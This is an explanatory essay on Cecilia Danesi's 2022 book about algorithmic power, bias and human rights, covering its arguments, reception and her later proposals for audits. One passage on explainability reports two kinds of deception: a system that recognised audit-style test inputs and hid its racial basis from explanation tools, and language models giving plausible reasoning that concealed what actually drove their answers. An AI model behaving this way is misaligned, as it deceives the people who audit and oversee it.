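# Cecilia Danesi's "El imperio de los algoritmos" (2022): arguments and reception

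## How the book came about and whom it was written for

*El imperio de los algoritmos: IA inclusiva, ética y al servicio de la humanidad* ("The Empire of Algorithms: Inclusive, Ethical AI in the Service of Humanity") is an introduction to artificial intelligence (AI) and human rights by the Argentine lawyer Cecilia Celeste Danesi. Editorial Galerna, a Buenos Aires publisher, released it in October 2022; the e-book edition (Danesi, 2022) is dated 1 October. The 278-page book, written in Spanish for general readers, covers software that ranks, predicts or decides about people in fields such as health care, the courts and public policy. Sáenz Leandro (2024) reviewed it in a Barcelona journal of international affairs under the title *Datificación, gobernanza y poder algorítmico*, calling it a broad and accessible analysis of how AI and "datafication", the conversion of everyday life into data,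 shape present-day societies.

### Danesi's work on AI before the book

Danesi came to the subject through the law faculty of the University of Buenos Aires (UBA). She opened the faculty's first course on AI and law, according to *Cecilia Celeste Danesi*, the software company Globant's profile of her for its 2022 awards for women in technology. The profile also lists a TED talk on algorithmic bias, which occurs when a system consistently treats some groups worse than others without good reason, and her efforts to explain the problem on social media. She therefore had some experience with audiences outside her profession by 2022, when the book came out.

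She was also one of two deputy directors of a postgraduate programme at UBA, the *Programa de Actualización en Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho*, under the jurist Juan Gustavo Corvalán. The brochure for its second edition is undated but links to a syllabus uploaded in March 2020. The organisers described the programme as the only one in Spanish-speaking America devoted entirely to the effect of AI on law. Its teachers included programmers, engineers, economists, psychologists and doctors as well as lawyers and judges. The organisers promised classes "como si vieses una serie" (as if you were watching a TV series), and Sáenz Leandro later found a similarly friendly manner in the book.

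In these years Danesi wrote mostly for jurists. She edited a series of collected volumes on AI, emerging technologies and law with the legal publisher Hammurabi. The third volume, *Inteligencia artificial, tecnologías emergentes y derecho 3*, came out in the same year as the book and includes her interview with Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI (Danesi, 2022). The earlier volumes follow the format of a law series, with commentary on court rulings, reviews of other legal books and a general bibliography. They also contain summaries of research by students on the UBA course. The students' topics in the first volume included facial recognition, the use of AI to select job applicants and liability for accidents involving assisted driving.

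The scholarly part of that first volume opens with a chapter by Danesi, "Inteligencia artificial y derecho" ("Artificial Intelligence and Law"), which is the closest thing to an early sketch of the book. The chapter most likely dates from late 2020 or early 2021, between one and two years before the book. The first volume includes a commentary on a Buenos Aires appeal court's decision of August 2020 in *Denegri*, a case about whether Google had to stop linking to old material about a television personality, and the second volume already discusses a European proposal of April 2021.

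It fills about 46 pages, and its section titles show how much of the book's territory Danesi had already marked out:

- bias and human rights, with "an approach towards gender equality";
- the use that others make of people's data;
- liability for damage that AI causes;
- the rights of consumers and users;
- AI in health care, public administration and the legal profession;
- social networks, human rights and the profiling of users;
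- deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images, video or sound), and copyright in works made with AI.

The longest section, at about ten pages, concerns lawyers and courts. In it Danesi discussed crime-prevention software and two systems meant to assist judges, COMPAS and Prometea. COMPAS, an American program, scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Corvalán's team developed Prometea at the Buenos Aires city prosecutor's office to draft routine legal opinions. Gender bias got about four pages, the same as civil liability and consumer rights.

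The book divides its space differently from the earlier text. Bias grew from those few pages into a full chapter, the fourth by Sáenz Leandro's account, with a classification that Danesi called the "P.E.A. formula". Surveillance also became a chapter, and the environmental impact of AI, which had no section in the earlier text, now had a substantial place. Civil liability seems to have received less space, since Sáenz Leandro reports no chapter on it, though a reviewer's summary is weak evidence for what a book leaves out. The change of readership probably explains some of these differences, because who pays compensation, and under which legal regime, matters more to a practising lawyer than to someone who wants to know why an app shows them one thing and hides another.

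Danesi and the philosopher Tomás Balmaceda wrote another chapter in the same volume. They began with what technology is and whether machines can think, then turned to the responsibilities of the people who design technology and to the international documents on the matter, which were about to grow in number.

### The rules under discussion in 2021 and 2022

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a regulation that would sort AI systems by risk. It would ban a few practices, such as "social scoring" by public authorities, and impose duties such as data checks and human oversight on high-risk systems, including those used in hiring or credit. Systems such as chatbots would face lighter transparency duties, and most other software would face no new obligations. Danesi knew the draft well. She and Enzo Maria Le Fevre Cervini had gone through it tier by tier in a chapter for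 the second Hammurabi volume. The Act was still a draft when her book came out, and the European Union adopted it in 2024.

UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture, moved faster, but with a text that is not legally binding. In November 2021 its member states, including Argentina, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. They agreed that people must remain responsible for what AI systems do, that governments should assess how such systems affect human rights, and that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The Recommendation has separate policy chapters on gender and the environment, which are also themes of Danesi's book. A senior UNESCO official endorsed the book.

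Two major international texts had appeared within eight months of each other, while Argentina, Danesi's own country, had no general law on AI. In a heading in her earlier chapter, Danesi had asked whether the European initiative was an example to follow. In the book she added an appendix on AI regulation across Ibero-America, the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries of both continents. Sáenz Leandro thought it an excellent introduction for readers who want to compare laws and debates in the region.

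OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI a topic of daily conversation, on 30 November 2022, two months after the e-book came out. Most of Danesi's readers in October had probably never typed a question to a language model. The AI she had to explain to them worked in the background, sorting, scoring and recommending. Text-generating systems were known in her circle, since the second Hammurabi volume has a chapter on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and the future of legal practice. But the general public had yet to encounter them, and a writer who wanted to warn people about AI first had to persuade them that they were already using it.

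### Readers without technical or legal training

That seems to have been close to Danesi's own view of her task. According to her guest biography for Teaching Python, a podcast on which she appeared in December 2023, she wrote the book to raise awareness about the good use of AI and about equal access and opportunities across society. She was blunter in Huawei's *Talking AI and algorithms in Spain* (2023), a recorded conversation from the company's training programme for young female leaders. "Most people are not aware that we are living in an empire of algorithms," she said, and she claimed that AI influences or manipulates most of the decisions people make. Both statements came after publication, so they are evidence of how she explained the book once it was out. Galerna's e-book listing adds little, because its description consists only of two endorsements.

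Sáenz Leandro describes the book as an introduction, written in a friendly, popular style for non-specialists who need the essential concepts before they can follow current debates about the uses and misuses of automation. The first chapter therefore begins by defining algorithms, machine learning and deep learning. The rest of Danesi's subject depends on these three terms, and an email spam filter is enough to show how they differ.

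An algorithm is a set of steps that turns inputs into a result. For example, a programmer could write a spam filter as a single rule that moves a message to the spam folder if it contains the word "prize" and the sender is not in the address book. The input is the message, and the result is the folder it goes to. Anyone who reads the rule can see why an email was moved to spam, and if the rule is bad, it is fairly obvious who wrote it.

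Machine learning means building software by fitting it to examples instead of writing every rule by hand. For a spam filter, the developer collects, say, 100,000 messages that users have already sorted into spam and ordinary mail. The program gives each feature of a message a number, called a weight. Suppose "prize" has a weight of 2, "urgent" a weight of 1 and a familiar sender a weight of −3, and the filter rejects any message with a total above 2. A stranger's email with both words scores 2 + 1 = 3 and goes to spam. The same email from a friend scores 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 and arrives. The program sets these weights itself during training. It starts with arbitrary values, compares its results with the users' sorting, and adjusts the weights a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the errors.

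Deep learning is machine learning with many layers of such sums. The first layer computes a set of numbers from the text of the message, the next layer uses those numbers as inputs, and so on until the final layer produces the result. Between layers, the program applies a simple operation, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Without such a step, a stack of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and the extra layers would add nothing. The largest models have many billions of weights. In *Sesgos fantásticos*, the computer scientist Valentin Barriere writes that deep-learning models pick up correlations between patterns in large sets of data, and that bigger systems can detect more complex phenomena but need more data.

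A human rights lawyer has good reason to take an interest in this technique. If the users who sorted those 100,000 messages had often thrown away legitimate mail written in clumsy Spanish by foreigners, the filter would learn to count clumsy Spanish as a sign of spam. It would then filter out foreigners' emails even though nobody had written a rule against foreigners. In a deep-learning system this would also be hard to detect, because no single weight stands for "foreigner". The damage is small with email, but the same technique can also rank job applicants or estimate whether a defendant will offend again.

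Danesi arranged the remaining chapters so that readers can use the terms they have just learnt. In the second, Sáenz Leandro reports, she clears up some common misconceptions and separates "visible" AI, such as autonomous weapons, from "invisible" AI, such as the automated decisions of online platforms. It makes sense to do this early for readers whose idea of AI may come from films. She then turns to the energy and resources used in training models, and after that to bias, for which she offers the mnemonic P.E.A., short for *Programador*, *Entrenamiento*, *Aprendizaje* (programmer, training, learning). The last two terms would mean very little to a reader who had skipped the opening chapter.

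After bias, Danesi turns to social networks and the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy exploited the data of millions of Facebook users, and then to surveillance, from facial recognition to social credit schemes. She leaves the remedies for the end. Sáenz Leandro notes that she draws examples from public administrations in several Latin American countries and elsewhere, so Latin American readers do not encounter the subject only through news from the United States and Europe. He also observes that she avoids an apocalyptic tone throughout and weighs the optimistic talk of innovation against the ethical problems.

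The main text deals with the law through references to international conventions and an approach based on human rights. The country-by-country legal material is in the appendix, so readers without legal training can skip it and those with some can use it to start comparing countries.

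## What the book argues about algorithmic power and bias

### Visible and invisible AI

Danesi's argument starts in the second chapter, where she divides AI into visible and invisible kinds. Her example of the visible kind is autonomous weapons, which have provoked campaigns and years of talks at the United Nations because anyone can see what is at stake when a machine selects a target. A platform that decides which job advertisements a person sees attracts much less attention, since the user has no way of knowing about the advertisements it doesn't show.

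Discrimination law relies heavily on complaints, and people complain about events they know of, such as a refusal letter or a dismissal. If a platform never shows a woman a vacancy, she has no refusal to appeal. If she suspected discrimination, she would have to compare what she was shown with what many men in her position were shown, and usually only the platform has that data.

A weakness of this division is that it depends on what people notice, which varies between people and over time. Passengers who see a camera on a station ceiling cannot tell whether software is comparing their faces with a list. Chatbots have made AI far more visible since the book came out, but people who know they are talking to a machine may still not know how its developer has shaped the answers. The two terms therefore describe public awareness better than they describe kinds of technology, and they do not rank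 harms by seriousness.

Sáenz Leandro reports that the same chapter deals with technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt. An author who wants human rights to limit automation has to reject that idea, since limits make sense only if people can still choose what to automate. He also says Danesi raises the problem of "autonomía paternalista" (paternalistic autonomy) there, but he doesn't define the term.

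### The energy that training uses

Danesi next discusses the energy used to train models. The basic way to calculate the resulting emissions is to multiply the power of the processors by the hours they run, add a margin for cooling and other overheads, and multiply the result by the carbon emissions per kilowatt-hour of the local electricity supply. For example, 100 processors of 400 watts each, running for ten days, use 9,600 kilowatt-hours, or 11,520 with a 20% overhead. That produces about 4.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, but under 0.6 tonnes on one that emits 50 grams.

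Her answer is "green algorithms" and AI "green by design", meaning that developers treat energy use as a design requirement from the start. In the example above, they could train a smaller model, stop training sooner, buy more efficient processors or move the work to a cleaner grid. Spain's national AI strategy had already announced a programme for green algorithms in 2020. According to Sáenz Leandro, Danesi also acknowledged the technology industry's contradictions on this point. One obvious difficulty is that people tend to use more computation when it becomes cheaper and more efficient.

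Danesi's focus on the energy used in training fitted the evidence of 2022, but it now covers only part of the problem. The best-known figures from before the book concern training. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez, Le and colleagues, 2021) estimated that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Attention has since shifted towards the energy that models consume in use. Google reported in August 2025 that a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, about 5.4 billion prompts consume as much energy as training GPT-3 did, and a service with a billion prompts a day would reach that total in less than a week.

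### The P.E.A. formula

In an interview for Silicon Republic's *Abstract, ubiquitous and opaque* (2023), Danesi said that algorithmic bias had affected her most when she began to study AI, and that it led her to specialise in AI, gender equality and human rights. Her book sorts bias by whether it comes from the programmer, the training or the learning. Sáenz Leandro gives these three labels without her definitions, so their exact boundaries are uncertain. In the ordinary sense of the labels, programmer bias comes from choices that people write into a system, training bias from the examples that developers train it on, and learning bias from what the system picks up once it is in use.

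In an invented hiring example, a company receives applications from 100 men and 100 equally qualified women, and its software shortlists 40 of the men and 20 of the women. The women's selection rate is half the men's, a ratio of 0.5. American regulators have long used a four-fifths rule of thumb, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The company would have had to shortlist 32 women to reach that ratio. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the software treated both groups alike, a gap this large in either direction would occur about once in 500 such rounds.

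The programmer could have caused the gap with one line of code. Suppose the software rejects everyone who has spent more than a year out of work and shortlists the better half of those who remain. If the rule excludes 20 of the men and 60 of the women, often because they took time off to raise children, 80 men and 40 women remain, and shortlisting half of each group gives 40 men and 20 women. The programmer need not have thought about women at all. An investigator can find the rule by reading the code and confirm its effect by deleting it and running the same 200 applications again. The 60 places should then go to roughly 30 men and 30 women.

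Training could produce the same numbers without any such rule, just as the spam filter learnt to treat clumsy Spanish as a sign of spam. Here the software would learn from the past decisions of managers who had mostly hired men. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had run into this problem with an experimental recruiting tool. The tool was trained on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon abandoned it. To test whether past records caused the gap, the investigator can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in such a word, then retrain the software on corrected records. If the gap closes, the old records were probably responsible.

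Researchers at the United Nations Development Programme have since warned that hiring algorithms tend to reproduce the historical biases of labour markets, according to Ekos Negocios' *PNUD advierte que la IA con sesgos reales*.

Bias learned in use takes longer to appear. The software may start by selecting 30 men and 30 women, then adjust its weights according to which profiles recruiters open. If they open men's profiles more often, the software moves more men up the list, where recruiters open their profiles even more often. After some months, it selects 40 men and 20 women. A copy of the original version is useful evidence in this case. If it selects 30 men and 30 women from the same 200 applications, the gap arose in use.

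Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the standard real example. Within hours of going online in 2016, it was producing racist and homophobic messages, and Microsoft took it off Twitter. The company mainly blamed Tay's exchanges with trolls. Juan Antonio Cordero adds that people can deliberately manipulate such a system, either by interacting with it or through its training.

### Where the three categories run into trouble

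The categories overlap. Somebody at Amazon chose those ten years of CVs, so the same bias counts as a training bias and, in a sense, a programmer's bias. Training and learning also differ mainly in timing, because in both cases software adjusts its weights to examples. If Danesi meant by "learning" the adjustment itself, it would be very hard to separate from training.

An investigator who checks an algorithm's variables may still miss discrimination. In the 2023 interview, Danesi said that people do not need an algorithm's mathematical formula, but do need to know its variables and their weights. In her example, anyone can see that a system for awarding university scholarships discriminates if race is one of its variables. This works for a crude system, but software can also discriminate through a proxy, a variable that stands in for another, as career gaps stood in for sex in the hiring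 example. Buchman (2025), in a paper for a UN Women expert meeting, lists proxies for gendered social roles, historical data and designs built around male behaviour among the ways court software reproduces discrimination. She writes that COMPAS substantially overpredicts women's risk of reoffending. Removing sex from the variables would not necessarily help, because if women reoffend less often than men with the same criminal record, a system that ignores sex will overestimate those women's risk.

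Bias from a badly chosen target is even harder to classify. Suppose hiring software predicts who will stay for five years, and women have left the company sooner because it refused them part-time work. The records are accurate, the code contains no rule about women or careers, and the software learns nothing after release. The fault lies in the decision to treat length of stay as merit. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found a similar fault in American health care. The software was meant to find patients who needed extra help, but it predicted what they would cost. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software rated Black patients as less in need. Removing the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected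 for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Under P.E.A., such a mistake would have to count as the programmer's, provided "programmer" includes the managers and clients who decide what a system is for. That stretches the label and could lead readers to blame an engineer for a decision that managers or clients made.

Misuse after release fits this classification less well. A company might buy software designed to pick warehouse staff and use it to choose managers. The programmer did nothing wrong, the training data suited the original purpose, and the software has learned nothing new. A comic by the research group Data Responsibly covers such cases in its list of sources of bias, which are the data, the design, the objectives people set and the way they use the system. The comic also presents an older division by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 distinguished pre-existing, technical and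 emergent bias. Emergent bias appears when people use a system in circumstances its designers did not plan for, as in the warehouse example.

The omission has legal consequences because the source of a bias affects who should answer for it. Nardocci, in *Artificial Intelligence and Gender Equality*, lists the manufacturer, the programmer, the organisation that deploys the system and the end user as candidates, and leaves the choice between them open. P.E.A. has an obvious place for only one of the four, so it is incomplete as a classification for lawyers. It works well for the more modest purpose of showing readers new to machine learning that a system can discriminate even though nobody told it to.

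### Platforms and elections

The chapter on social networks moves from faulty decisions about individuals to influence over whole populations. Its background is the business model of online advertising. *Big data y política. El poder de los algoritmos*, a 2017 article, describes how Facebook profiles its users to target advertisements, and notes that the company paid 19 billion dollars for WhatsApp in 2014 although the app earned almost nothing. Danesi reviews Facebook's election experiments, the Cambridge Analytica affair and Twitter's part in political campaigns. She concludes that private platforms have power over public debate, which affects freedom of expression and protection from discrimination.

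Sáenz Leandro does not say which experiments she discusses. The most famous took place on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. Bond, Fariss, Jones and colleagues (2012) published it as *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. Facebook divided its adult American users who logged in that day into groups at random:

- About 60 million people saw a reminder to vote at the top of their feed, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had already clicked it.
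- About 611,000 saw the same reminder without the friends.
- About 613,000 saw no reminder.

The researchers then matched some six million users with public voting records. People who saw the version with friends were 0.39% more likely to vote than people who saw nothing, while the version without friends had no measurable effect. They estimated that the message led directly to about 60,000 additional votes and to another 280,000 through users' friends, together equal to about 0.14% of the voting-age population. Several of the same researchers again found a significant effect in a repeat of the experiment at the 2012 presidential election.

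This is good evidence for part of Danesi's claim. A private company changed how many people voted and didn't tell them they were in an experiment. The effect per person was tiny, but small effects can decide close elections. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain pointed out in 2014 that a platform could show such a reminder only to supporters of the party it preferred, and that outsiders would struggle to notice. In 2010, however, Facebook chose the groups at random, and the study measured whether people voted, not whom they voted for. It showed a way to influence an election but gave no evidence that Facebook had tried to favour one side.

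The breach of privacy in the Cambridge Analytica case is beyond serious dispute, but the evidence that the firm influenced votes is weaker. In 2014 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan offered Facebook users a personality quiz through an app. Roughly 270,000 people installed it, and the app also collected data about their friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people could have been affected. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica's parent company. Cambridge Analytica later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and boasted that it could tailor messages to voters' personalities. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook five billion dollars over its handling of users' data.

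Nobody has shown that Cambridge Analytica changed a significant number of votes. After a long investigation, Britain's Information Commissioner told Parliament in 2020 that the firm had mostly used widely available techniques and that some of its own staff had doubted how reliable its work was. Campaigns in general also find it hard to change minds. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated the average effect on voters' choice of candidate at zero, although few of those experiments involved online advertising. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in Britain and found that the models could shift opinions, but that tailoring the argument to the individual added very little.

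There is a similar dispute about whether the ordinary ranking of posts shapes political views. In *Los altavoces son algorítmicos, pero la voluntad es humana*, González-Bailón and Pérez Colomé argue that algorithms radicalise people much less than is commonly believed and amplify disinformation mainly where demand for it already exists. An experiment by Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) supports this view. They gave tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 US election and found no significant change in polarisation.

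By contrast, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of about 1,250 X users for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Showing people more or fewer hostile partisan posts shifted their feelings about the other party by around two points on a 100-point scale. Ranking therefore seems to have some influence, but a modest one over the periods researchers can study. Danesi said in 2023 that AI influences or manipulates most of people's decisions, which goes well beyond what any of these experiments found.

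### Surveillance and Latin America

Danesi's sixth chapter covers facial recognition, which connects surveillance with the earlier chapter on bias because developers have often trained it on unbalanced collections of faces. Ortiz de Zarate (2023), in *Sesgos de género en la inteligencia artificial*, uses facial recognition to illustrate what she considers the most frequent cause of gender bias, the over-representation of men in the data. The classic study, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), measured how accurately three commercial systems identified the gender of parliamentarians from photographs. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The three companies had reduced the gap considerably by the following year. But Ekos Negocios reports that UN Development Programme researchers still find that misidentifications disproportionately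 affect women, above all racialised women, while the technology spreads quickly through Latin America.

Better accuracy would solve only part of the problem, because a system that recognises everyone equally well discriminates less but is also more effective for tracking people.

Social credit is a less suitable example of algorithmic power than its reputation suggests, because officials run much of it with ordinary lists. Sáenz Leandro does not specify which schemes Danesi describes, but the term usually refers to China, where the government published a plan for a social credit system in 2014. China has no single national score for every citizen, though many foreign reports described one. Its courts keep a blacklist of people who fail to comply with judgments and bar them from buying plane tickets, regulators keep records on companies, and some cities have tried points schemes for residents.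 These schemes show what a state can do by combining its records, with or without machine learning.

Danesi argues that a lack of transparency and regulation, together with the power of the large technology companies, worsens the threats to privacy and other rights in Latin America. Sáenz Leandro does not identify Danesi's Latin American examples, so it is unclear whether she discusses the dispute over facial recognition in Buenos Aires. That dispute reached a critical point just before her book appeared and is a good test of her claim.

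In April 2019 the city government introduced a system that compared faces on security cameras with a national list of fugitives. That July the police held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days over a robbery committed by someone else with the same first name and surname. An official had entered the wrong identity number in the list, so the software matched his face to the record it was given. The Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (O.D.I.A.), an association that works on law and technology, later brought a collective action against the city. According to the brief from the digital-rights organisation Derechos Digitales, O.D.I.A. asked the court to review the ministerial resolution behind the system and Law 6,339, which had added the system to the city's security legislation.

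A judge suspended the system in April 2022. Evidence in the case indicated that the city had requested biometric data on millions of people, although the list of fugitives had only tens of thousands of names. On 7 September 2022, weeks before Galerna released the book, another judge, Andrea Liberatori, ruled that the city had operated the system unconstitutionally. An appeal court upheld the main part of her decision in April 2023. By then there was enough litigation on the subject for Argentina's public defence service, the Ministerio Público de la Defensa, to devote a case-law bulletin to it, *Nuevas tecnologías y derecho*.

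The case supports Danesi on transparency, since the scale of the data requests came out only because an association sued. It suggests a somewhat different diagnosis on regulation, because Buenos Aires did have a law. The law limited the system to fugitives and provided for a special committee of the city legislature and the ombudsman to supervise it, but Liberatori found that this supervision had not worked in practice. Neither the wrong identity number nor the excessive data requests came from the programmer, the training or the learning.

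## What the book proposes, and how Danesi developed it up to 2026

Danesi proposes remedies in several chapters. According to Sáenz Leandro, in her discussion of bias she calls for explainable algorithms and for transparency wherever AI influences public life. When discussing social networks, she asks for standardised algorithmic audits, ethical review during development, and limits on automation, especially where a decision affects fundamental rights. She ends the book by calling for more diverse design, human control and specific laws.

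Sáenz Leandro sums up Danesi's approach in his own formula, "human control + right to information = right to informed decisions". The arrest of Guillermo Ibarrola in Buenos Aires illustrates why both human control and information are necessary. He could hardly have asked for a check of the identity number without knowing that software had matched his face, and knowing this would have helped him little unless an official had the authority to make the check.

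### Explanations

Explainability is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for a system's result in terms a person can understand. A scholarship scheme that awards three points for good grades and two for low income is easy to explain, because any applicant can redo the sum. A deep-learning system may have billions of weights, and listing them would not explain its result. In her 2023 interview with Silicon Republic, Danesi called such systems "opaque" and concluded that societies have to decide in which areas to use them. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the European law, includes the same difficulty among the reasons for regulation and gives hiring as an example of a decision whose fairness may be hard to assess.

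Developers often try to get around the problem with a second program that explains the first. It makes hundreds of slightly altered copies of one applicant's file (a lower income, a year less experience) and records which changes affect the result most. The resulting explanation can be false. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that judged real people by their race, but learnt to recognise the altered copies, which look slightly unnatural, and judged those by a harmless variable. The explaining programs then pointed to the harmless variable. Chatbots can also give false explanations of their own answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael, Perez and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models began to favour "A" on new questions too, and justified it with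 plausible reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern.

Danesi comes closest to an answer with her proposal to choose the areas. If a university may only use a scheme that applicants can recalculate, it doesn't need a second program that people would have to trust. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a fuller case for this in 2019, and argued that simple models are often about as accurate as opaque ones on orderly records such as criminal histories. The rule would sacrifice more accuracy in radiology, because deep learning is much better than simple models at reading images, so it suits courts and welfare offices better than hospitals.

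### How an audit works

An audit can uncover discrimination even in a system that nobody can explain, because auditors can compare its results for different groups. In 2024, Danesi and Torres Jarrín made audits central to *Auditing Algorithms As Way To Prevent Algorithmic Bias*, a policy paper for the T20, a network of think tanks that advises the G20 governments. They called for mandatory supervision of high-risk algorithms and wrote that ethical principles without legal force end up having no effect. They treated transparency as the first step, since auditors need to know a system's objectives and variables. They also proposed an international treaty on disruptive technologies and a G20 "Tech Ambassador" to deal with large technology companies. The G20 leaders, who met in Brazil that November, mentioned bias, explainability and human oversight in their declaration but did not commit to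 mandatory audits.

The paper does not set out an audit procedure, but common practice is fairly clear. If a city uses software to choose which welfare claims to investigate for fraud, auditors first establish what the software is for, whom it affects and what happens to the people it flags. They then examine the training data, because if the records show only whom the city investigated in the past, the software may have learnt the habits of investigators instead of the signs of fraud. Next, they run the system on cases with known outcomes and compare the results by group. Finally, they talk to caseworkers and claimants, because staff may treat a flag as proof of guilt even when the software works as intended. Danesi similarly writes that audits should be social and legal as well as technical.

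Whether software appears to treat two groups equally can depend on the measure used. Suppose two districts have 1,000 claims each, of which 100 are fraudulent in the north and 200 in the south. The software flags 100 northern and 200 southern claims, and half of the flags in each district are correct, so by that measure it treats the districts alike. But it has flagged 50 of the 900 honest claimants in the north (5.6%) and 100 of the 800 in the south (12.5%), so an honest southerner is more than twice as likely to face an investigation.

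*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reported that COMPAS, an American program that scores defendants, wrongly rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, against 23% of white ones. The developer replied that a given score predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. When the two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect system generally cannot satisfy both standards, so auditors should choose a measure and defend it before they see the results.

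Auditors' access matters just as much. Auditors who can only submit test cases may find a gap between groups, but they need the training data, code and weights to trace its cause. Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside testing alone is too weak. Companies tend to cite trade secrets in response, and Danesi said in 2023 that demanding an algorithm's formula could conflict with intellectual property. Auditors may also lack data on race or health, which privacy law protects. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the European Union eased that problem in 2026 by giving developers more room to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias.

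Danesi compares algorithmic audits with the external review of company accounts and wants independent, interdisciplinary teams to carry them out. One difficulty with this model is that companies normally pay the accountants who review them. In 2020, for example, the recruitment-software firm HireVue hired ORCAA, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's auditing company. HireVue announced that its software had done well on fairness, but the policy researcher Alex Engler objected that the audit had covered only one use of it, assessing candidates early in their careers.

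New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which Danesi and Torres Jarrín cite as a model, is the best test of what follows from a bad audit result. Since July 2023, employers there who use these tools have had to get a yearly independent audit and publish selection rates by sex and race. But the law sets no minimum standard, so an employer can publish poor results and keep the tool unless someone sues under ordinary discrimination law. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Many of the others may have had no duty to publish, because employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, where his own staff found at least 17 possible violations.

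An audit law probably needs a regulator that can order a correction, have the system retested and suspend it in the meantime. Danesi wants auditors to propose corrections, but she does not explain in the 2024 paper or her later article who would enforce them or who would pay.

### Whether people really control the decision

Danesi's rule on human control, in its 2025 wording, is that no relevant decision should rest exclusively on an algorithm. A clerk who approves whatever the computer recommends satisfies that wording. A clerk who receives 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes to review each one.

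Even experts with more time tend to defer to the machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists had the image in front of them and years of training, which is more than most officials have when they review a risk score.

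Human control can be made more real by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the computer's, and by inserting wrong results to find out how many the reviewers catch. The EU's Court of Justice moved in the same direction in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, even when a bank employee signs the final decision. Danesi's 2025 article does not address reviewers' deference to the computer, though her demand that audits examine a system's real impact could reasonably extend to the people who review its results.

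### The "algorithmic social contract"

Danesi's article *Reescribir las reglas colectivas en la era de la 'algocracia'* appeared in November 2025 in issue 128 of *Telos*, a magazine of the Fundación Telefónica in Spain. By then she co-directed a master's programme on the ethical governance of AI in Salamanca and belonged to an expert group of the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI. In the article, she describes an "algocracy" in which real power lies in mathematical formulas that most people cannot decipher and that serve the few who hold that power.

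The philosopher John Danaher had already used the word "algocracy" in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where he worried that people could lose any meaningful part in public decisions even if algorithms decided well. Danesi is more concerned with ownership. Her claim that algorithms shape lives at least as much as a parliament's decisions is hard to test, and it leaves out that a parliament can regulate the algorithms.

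Her answer adapts Rousseau's idea that people give up part of their freedom in return for security and equal rights. The new contract would be a collective agreement on the limits of AI and on who is responsible for it. Governments would set clear rules, companies would design products that respect human dignity, and citizens would learn enough about AI to take part in the debate. She adds that people train an algorithm every time they use it. This is true of many recommendation systems, but developers of other systems fix the model's weights before release and do not always use customers' data for later training.

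The contract has four commitments. Each has a counterpart among the book's remedies, and the AI Act covers each only in part:

| Danesi's commitment in 2025 | Counterpart in the 2022 book | Nearest rule in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory audits of high-risk systems | Audits as an increasingly standard practice | Developers assess most high-risk systems themselves |
| Public transparency about AI in institutions and essential services | Transparency where AI affects public life | Public authorities must register most high-risk systems they use |
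| Human responsibility for relevant decisions | Human control | Developers must make oversight possible, and users must assign competent people to it |
| Diversity in design and supervision | More diverse design | Voluntary codes of conduct encourage diverse teams |

The clearest change, shown in the first row, is that Danesi moved from promoting audits to demanding that the law require them. This change predates the article, because she said in 2023 that high-risk systems must undergo audits.

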